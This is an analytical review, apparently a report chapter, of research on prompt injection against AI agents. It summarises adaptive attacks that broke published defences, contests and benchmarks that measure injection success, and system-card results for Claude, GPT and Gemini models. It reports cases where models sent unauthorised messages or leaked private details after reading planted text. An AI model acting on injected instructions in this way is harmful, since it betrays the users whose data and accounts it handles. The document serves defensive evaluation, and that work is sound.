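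The second experiment put two requests into one email from a colleague. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, such as confirming a deal with a supplier. GPT-5.2 also sent the unauthorised message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, as if permission for one request covered both. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could evidently follow the boundary once the user stated it.

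### The argument from indistinguishable contexts

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training will remove such errors completely. Suppose an assistant can pay travel refunds, and an email states that the head of department has approved one. In one possible situation this is true and the assistant should pay. In another the sender made it up. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. Therefore

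Pr[pays the false claim] + Pr[refuses the true claim] = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, and a fixed rule is always wrong in one of the two situations. A more intelligent model would face the same choice because the assistant lacks information, whereas the theorems on filters mostly concern what an algorithm can compute.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that two such situations exist, as the paper clearly states. It does not show that they exist in every deployment. The paper predicts that they will become common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent any number of contexts and each method of checking covers only some of them. This is plausible, but it is not part of the theorem.

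The condition is also stricter than it looks, because "everything the assistant can observe" includes whatever it could look up. If the user had really written the earlier message that the attacker forged, the user's sent mail would normally contain a copy. The 96.7% comes from an experiment in which the assistant couldn't check, because it had only a single email and a tool for sending. It was also instructed to send appropriate replies directly, without asking the user.

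### Checking the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian name several ways to tell the true claim from the false one. A cryptographic signature can prove that a message came from the head of department's account. The assistant can also ask the user, or look for the approval in a second channel that the sender of an email cannot edit, such as the company's expense system. Once any of these checks gives different results for the two claims, the theorem no longer applies to that pair.

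Each check has a weakness. A signature identifies an account, so it doesn't help if an intruder is using the account or if an honest sender is mistaken. Asking the user becomes less effective the more often the agent does it, as Willison warned about CaMeL. A second channel is only as secure as the controls on who can write to it.

Checks also take time, but not every action needs one. Suppose that one in 100 claims that a payment was approved is false, that paying on a false claim costs the company $1,000, and that refusing a true one costs $5 in delay. Per 100 claims, paying them all costs $1,000 and refusing them all costs $495. If a reliable check costs $1, checking them all costs $100. If a wrong action does only $50 of damage, acting without a check is cheapest. These sums change if attackers notice that the assistant acts without checking, because they will then send more false claims.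 *ARGUS* (2026), a defence for agents whose next step depends on what they read, sensibly checks just before an action that changes something.

A human assistant with the same email would face the same dilemma, since the theorem holds for anyone who has to decide. The prompt used to generate the paired emails even specified claims that would fool a careful human reader. In an office, though, the assistant can phone the head of department, and the company can require a second signature for large payments. An experienced assistant also knows what the employer usually allows, unlike a temp on the first day, and the models also improved when they had some history. The human has one advantage over the model, because an attacker can try 45 drafts on a copy of a model before sending one, but a person who received 45 versions of the same request would become suspicious.

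Even an agent that could check every fact about a request might not know whether the user would want it carried out. Suppose the user has only said "deal with my email", and a colleague writes to ask for the sales figures. A signature can prove that the colleague sent the request, and the staff directory can confirm that the colleague works there, but neither shows whether the user would want the assistant to send the figures. A good human assistant would ask the user once and remember the answer.

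## Do published defences survive attackers who adapt to them?

No agent can always know what its user would want, so developers judge a defence by how many attacks it stops in tests. Many papers report that almost no attacks succeeded. Those figures often come from tests with a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who studies the defence first may do much better.

### The lesson from image classifiers

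Slight changes to pixels can fool image classifiers, and researchers learned over several years that defences against such changes can fail when attackers adapt to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Then *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference merely hid the information that standard attacks use to choose which pixels to change, and new attacks got around all seven.

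The 2018 paper also gave the usual definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model.

By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the defences' original papers.

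Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody had tested the techniques well enough to know whether they had any value. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, one approach, adversarial training, still holds up in tests, but it is hard to scale to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Twelve defences for language models

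Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and warns the model about it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
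- Training defences change the model. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train it on injections, and Circuit Breakers on jailbreaks.
- Filters classify text as safe or unsafe. The four were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is supposed not to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably came from planted text.

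The attackers all worked in a loop. They tried a text on the defended system, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. In some experiments, an algorithm calculated the revisions from the model's internals. In others, reinforcement learning trained an attacking model, or a language model rewrote earlier attempts using feedback. People also attacked some of the systems by hand.

The table shows results for the rewriting method on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A scenario counts as lost if the search found a working attack within 800 queries. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

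| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
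| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, the fixed attack gave a rough idea of which defences would do better, since PIGuard and MELON had the lowest rates in both tests. It gave no idea of how often they would fail. On GPT-5 Mini it was no use at all, because it never succeeded, with or without a defence. (Protect AI's detector seems to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but its figure leaves out some goals that the detector made impossible.)

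The other defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but a trained attacker bypassed it every time and made the model do a different task about as accurately as if there were no defence. Trained attackers also succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences.

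Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other defences that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked in most of these scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. So the study is strong evidence against filters, added instructions and training on ready-made attacks, but it doesn't show whether isolation works. It also didn't test a model trained against an attacker that keeps learning, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

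### The human competition

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The challenges combined AgentDojo tasks with ten models and five of the defences. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place.

Human contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The contestants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them worked on each scenario while the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

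Most individual submissions failed. MELON reduced the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 43.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 28.8% of the time without it. These rates are a poor way to rank defences because contestants choose how often to repeat a trick that works, so the higher rate may not mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker.

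### Google's tests of Gemini

A model's developer can run such tests before release. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. In each test, an invented conversation contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation, where the attacker had planted text meant to make Gemini send them the detail. The attacker could not see the conversation, so the same text had to work on many conversations. The researchers tested it on 500 that they had set aside.

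Without defences, at least one of three automated attacks produced a text that succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

They then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using the meeting invitation and the passport number. The table gives the success rate of the best text from any of the three attacks. The attacker developed the text against Gemini without the defence for the middle column, and against Gemini with the defence for the last column.

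| Defence | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the incoming text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the incoming text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
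| Classifier that reads the incoming text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two defences did better against the adaptive attacker than against an attacker who reused texts developed elsewhere. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the adaptive attacker's search poor feedback. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked, so this result doesn't make the defences strong, and the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

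The last classifier judges only whether the response is a plausible answer to what the user asked. It never sees the stranger's text, so an attacker can't address it directly. But Shi and colleagues warn that this classifier and the warning probably suit their simple test, in which the attacker needs one tool call, and may do worse against attacks with several steps. The warning also told Gemini not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wants to send their passport number to a travel agent.

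Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from this work. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran the attacks afresh on Gemini 2.5, and one succeeded 94.6% of the time on the meeting invitation, a tool the training had not covered, and 53.6% of the time on email, which it had covered. Another attack, which adds random-looking strings, fell from 98.6% to zero on the invitation. Adding the warning to the trained model cut the first attack's success rate on the invitation from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the older model with the warning.

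Shi and colleagues point out that the replay alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was. But the training helped, and they report no noticeable loss of general ability.

### A contest against an email assistant

Real attackers usually see less than the attackers in these experiments. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest closer to the email assistant's situation. Contestants wrote an email, a simulated user asked the assistant for a summary or a fact, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Contestants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages an email had passed, but never saw the assistant's output.

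The models were Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both weak by the standards of late 2026. The four defences were a text classifier from Microsoft, a language model acting as judge, Spotlighting, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal states for signs that it has drifted from its task. Some versions of the assistant combined all four.

In the first phase, contestants made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded, but teams could keep trying. This table shows the share of teams that eventually beat GPT-4o-mini on the hardest level and, across all levels and both models, the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success.

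| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported |

One team in six could still get past a system that stopped more than 99% of emails, even with every defence switched on. The averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and they vary greatly between teams.

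Avoiding detection also made attacks weaker. The assistant called the sending tool for about 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but for only 4% of those that escaped detection. An attacker has to get the same text past the defence and make the model act on it, and wording that helps with one can hurt the other.

In a second phase in 2025, the organisers improved the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Contestants made another 90,916 submissions, and none beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined. This is the best result for layered defences in any of the large contests described here, but the organisers changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which changes mattered.

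Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks on other models without these filters. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. A replay is also a static test, but hundreds of people had written the attacks used in this one.

### New defences and new attackers in 2026

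He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the same defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% in the static test and 41.8% in the adaptive one. The gap is smaller than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and part of it may arise because the adaptive test used only 40 cases, all known to be vulnerable.

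They also proposed their own defence, RETA, in which the model reasons before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The model trains against an attacker that earns extra reward for varying its attacks, so that the model learns to resist more than one kind. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

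*MINE* (2026) reports a filter that removes irrelevant passages from documents. An attack designed by the filter's developers, with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. Both defences need to be tested by outsiders, since the thirteen image defences had also mostly survived their own developers' adaptive attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an adaptive attacker could extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. In principle, an attacker could still get past such a filter by having the model encode the secret, as Glukhov and colleagues argue. A known secret is also much easier to recognise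 than an email the user wouldn't have wanted sent.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences last when they depend on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. RETA and Google's best classifier do this by starting from the user's request. They should be weaker on open-ended requests such as "deal with my email", because almost any reply could follow from such requests.

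Attackers have improved as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work in pairs on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. The agents attacked the model alone, without Google's other protections. They tried to make it carry out a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, so it could not resist simply by recognising that the action was dangerous.

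The result depended heavily on the attacker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when older Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 queries. When a copy of Argon was the attacker, the defending model resisted in 87 scenarios, and in only 66 when the attacker had the full budget of 320 queries. A developer who tested Argon only against the older models would have reported a perfect score, even though the test was adaptive.

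Published attack tools also go out of date. One open-source attacker from 2025 broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on, while a version of the new method broke 6 within 25 queries. Kurakin and colleagues cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* as evidence that attacks calculated from a model's internals work less well on larger, newer models.

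### Were the attackers given too much?

One objection to these studies is that the attackers could make hundreds of queries and sometimes had inside information. For instance, the automated search against filters received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could use up to 800 queries, but successful attacks usually took far fewer. The median was between 13 and 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. An attacker with a private account on the same product could make that many attempts in an afternoon. Keeping the defence secret didn't help much. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with it.

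A more convincing objection is that the models were weak. GPT-5 Mini resisted in 19 to 53% of scenarios where Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would overcome it, but they did not show this. Gemini 4 Argon did better still. These improvements came from the models, so they are not evidence that the filters in the 2025 study work.

A filter that attackers can beat may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder. The judge in the email contest required almost six times as many attempts as the text classifier, which matters if each attempt risks exposing the attacker. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a filter may hinder users too much to be worth using. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

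### What a fair test requires

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A defence can still rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does, but Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as working if a cluster of graphics chips could break it in a day.

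Researchers who have tested defences recommend that the attacker start once the defence is final, and start again if the developer changes it. They also recommend fitting the attack to the defence, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen image defences tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that testers should use the best attack for each case, not the best attack on average. If two attacks each succeed in a different half of the scenarios, each has a success rate of only 50%, but one or the other beats the defence in every scenario.

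Testers also have to check that a high-scoring attack actually broke the defence. Against StruQ, an attacking model learned to raise its score without revealing anything about the defence. It repeated a phrase many times, and language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. They also ask developers to try to break their own defences and to make it easy for other people to try. Even if all these attempts fail, they don't prove the defence secure.

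In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, and in 2025 human attackers still outperformed automated search. GPT-Red and the swarm of agents have weakened that claim. A developer can now run a strong adaptive test without hiring hundreds of people.

Isolation defences need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems. The attacker knows the policy and tries to forge the labels that record where data came from, talk the user into approving an action, or learn secrets from what the system allows and refuses. Testers also count how often the system asks for approval. Such tests are still needed alongside a proof like Dongol's, because its assumptions may not hold in a real system.

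## How often attacks succeed against the strongest models

Developers now test their strongest models against prompt injection before release and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The best published attack success rates have fallen a long way, though they come from benchmarks that contain different attacks. In November 2025, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one benchmark, the lowest rate of any model tested. In a September 2026 report, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on another. In the same report, a new automated attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5, which had looked nearly immune in July.

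### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people write injections and try them on leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes another. The competitions also supply attacks for benchmarks, so a developer can test a new model without organising another competition.

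The older benchmark is Agent Red Teaming, or ART. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, thousands of expert testers refined attacks on leading models, and Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several of them. The attackers' goals included making an agent reveal confidential data or carry out an unauthorised transaction. ART covers jailbreaks and both direct and indirect injections.

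By mid-2026 ART had become too easy. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's latest models had likewise saturated the usual robustness tests. Anthropic switched to the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with AI companies and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, operates a computer through its screen or calls other tools. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The benchmark contained 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models.

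This method of choosing attacks biases the results in both directions. The attacks are much stronger than what an ordinary inbox receives, but nobody adapts them to the model under test, so a patient attacker could do better. Models used in the competition are also at a disadvantage, because contestants tailored some attacks to them. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out every model that contestants had attacked.

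### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table compares this formula with measured rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic's July card.

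| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, because a model is easier to attack in some scenarios than in others. If each attempt in scenario *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of success, the share of scenarios where at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. That average is never higher than the formula's result for the average *p*.

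Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 are almost exactly what we would expect if each attempt worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, but the successes must be concentrated in some scenarios, or a hundred attempts would have succeeded in nearly all of them.

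In a test from Anthropic's July card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

A low average like this is less reassuring when attackers can choose where to attack, because someone who finds the one weak scenario can ignore the other 13. For a developer whose product resembles that scenario, the relevant attack success rate is 7.5% rather than the 0.54% average.

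The formula can also predict too few successes. It assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from each failure should improve. A benchmark that draws attempts from a fixed list cannot measure that improvement.

### Results by setting

Anthropic tests models with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Anthropic reported that against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. When the model operated a computer, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. These figures are for extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Without extended thinking, the success rate for computer use after 200 attempts was 28.6%.

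VentureBeat reported from the system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. Stronger attacks may explain much of the jump in computer-use success rates since Opus 4.5, three months earlier. Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger attacks for this setting because the existing ones no longer worked.

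Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, its predecessor from May, on the same scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use, and ten for browsing. Both models used extended thinking.

| Setting | Opus 4.8: attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios | Opus 5: attempts | Opus 5: scenarios | Opus 5 with safeguards: scenarios |
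|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 8 to 13 in every setting. On the IPI benchmark, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Both models faced the same attacks, so the improvement is real, at least for these kinds of attacks.

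Newer and more capable models are not always more resistant. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. (Mythos is offered to approved organisations. The public version, Fable, uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.) But in the July browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time. The rate for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, was 5.9%, according to VentureBeat's report on the card Anthropic published in May. The rate for Opus 4.8 is the same in both cards, which suggests that the test had not changed and that the newer Mythos was easier to hijack while browsing. The most resistant model in the July test was Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, at 0.93%.

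### The same model on a harder test

In September, Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had by then enlarged the IPI benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

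Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% in September, because the benchmark had changed. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same attacks. Comparing it with the July figure would suggest that the rate had only halved.

Fable 5.1's average attack success rate was low, but the rate again varied by setting. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Only five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, so one or two more would change the results noticeably.

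Gray Swan had also built a stronger version of Shade for coding by training it longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking. The probes in the last column are programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injection before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, with probes |
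|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

With 200 attempts per scenario, the newer Shade succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, with or without probes. The probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, so they would help against an attacker who has only one or two chances.

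Gray Swan had trained the older Shade on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Like the older Gemini attackers that never beat Gemini 4 Argon, it made the newer models look safer than they were. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote after the July results that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases", in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The September results support the emphasis on specific cases. (Schneier also wrote that preventing injection is known to be impossible in general, which goes further than the theorems do. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks.)

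Anthropic calls the newer test "highly permissive" because Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the target looks like, and each failure risks exposure. This objection is fair for an assistant that one company built for itself, but weaker for a popular coding agent, which attackers can install and practise on in private.

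### Which model was answering?

The September coding figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the behavior of an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests about hacking, and when it flags a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Coding tasks often trigger this classifier. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

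The newer Shade produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 took over about 64% of the requests, and roughly nine in ten of the attacks it faced succeeded. None of the 2,826 attacks on Fable 5.1 itself worked. The safeguard against people misusing the model for hacking had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection.

Even so, the 2,826 failed attacks do not show that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks. The classifier diverts attacks based on their content, so the ones it left for Fable 5.1 may have been weaker than the ones it diverted. A fair comparison would give both models the same attacks. Opus 5 did less well, since some attacks succeeded against the model itself as well as through the fallback.

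The fallback also helps explain why the rate for Opus 5 against the older Shade rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Anthropic first included fallbacks in these tests in September, when Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests meant for Opus 5.

The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", but a changed default setting meant the models could still think. In the July figures, thinking seemed to make little difference to how often attacks succeeded against Opus 5 when it operated a computer. In the corrected test, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it.

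### Conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reported large gains in robustness, including on its fixed set of known attacks. But Anthropic reported that on the IPI benchmark in July, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, only slightly below GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, had beaten Sol on OpenAI's fixed set but did worse on the benchmark, at 30.4%.

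Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its report deserves some suspicion. It helped build the benchmark, and the July card says that "we selected" the attacks and evaluated the Claude models. Anthropic had also used Gray Swan's attacks for several releases, and a developer can learn what a tester's attacks look like without training on the test. However, Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards in July, while its rivals' public services may have had some, which should have favoured the rivals.

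OpenAI's own estimate supports the less flattering result of 20.0%. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts with Gray Swan's attacks would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, but OpenAI's higher figure makes it hard to dismiss the rival's as an exaggeration.

More probably, both companies' results are valid. Training on one source of attacks taught Sol to resist those attacks and similar ones, but people in Gray Swan's competitions wrote a different kind. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in OpenAI's held-out tests, but those attacks dated from 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned of this kind of overfitting.

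Astra did better on both kinds of test, with a rate of 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. Smaller models in the GPT-6 series did worse. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an analysis of OpenAI's October system card in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, but an email assistant faces indirect ones, and about one in 35 of those succeeded against Sol.

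On the enlarged IPI benchmark in Anthropic's September card, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest non-Claude model, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with these rates because it comes from another company's test. A copy of Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked the original in 34% of scenarios, but this rate isn't comparable either, because the attacker could adapt to its target. It therefore doesn't show that Argon is weaker than models that faced a fixed list of attacks.

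Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the improvement. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its system card also has a section on prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

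### What zero successes in 129 scenarios means

In results from July, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that this result holds only with a feature called auto mode switched on. Auto mode combines the probes, which check incoming content, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they take effect, so an attacker has to get past both. Without any safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios.

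If 2.3% of scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Finding no successes therefore rules out only shares above 2.3%, with 95% confidence, and only for scenarios and attacks like those in the sample.

The kind of attack matters more than the sample size. For the September version of the browser test, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic says testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied them to the newer ones without revising them to get past auto mode. Again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, and one succeeded against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. These are good results for a static test, but several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also stopped nearly every attack that wasn't adapted to them.

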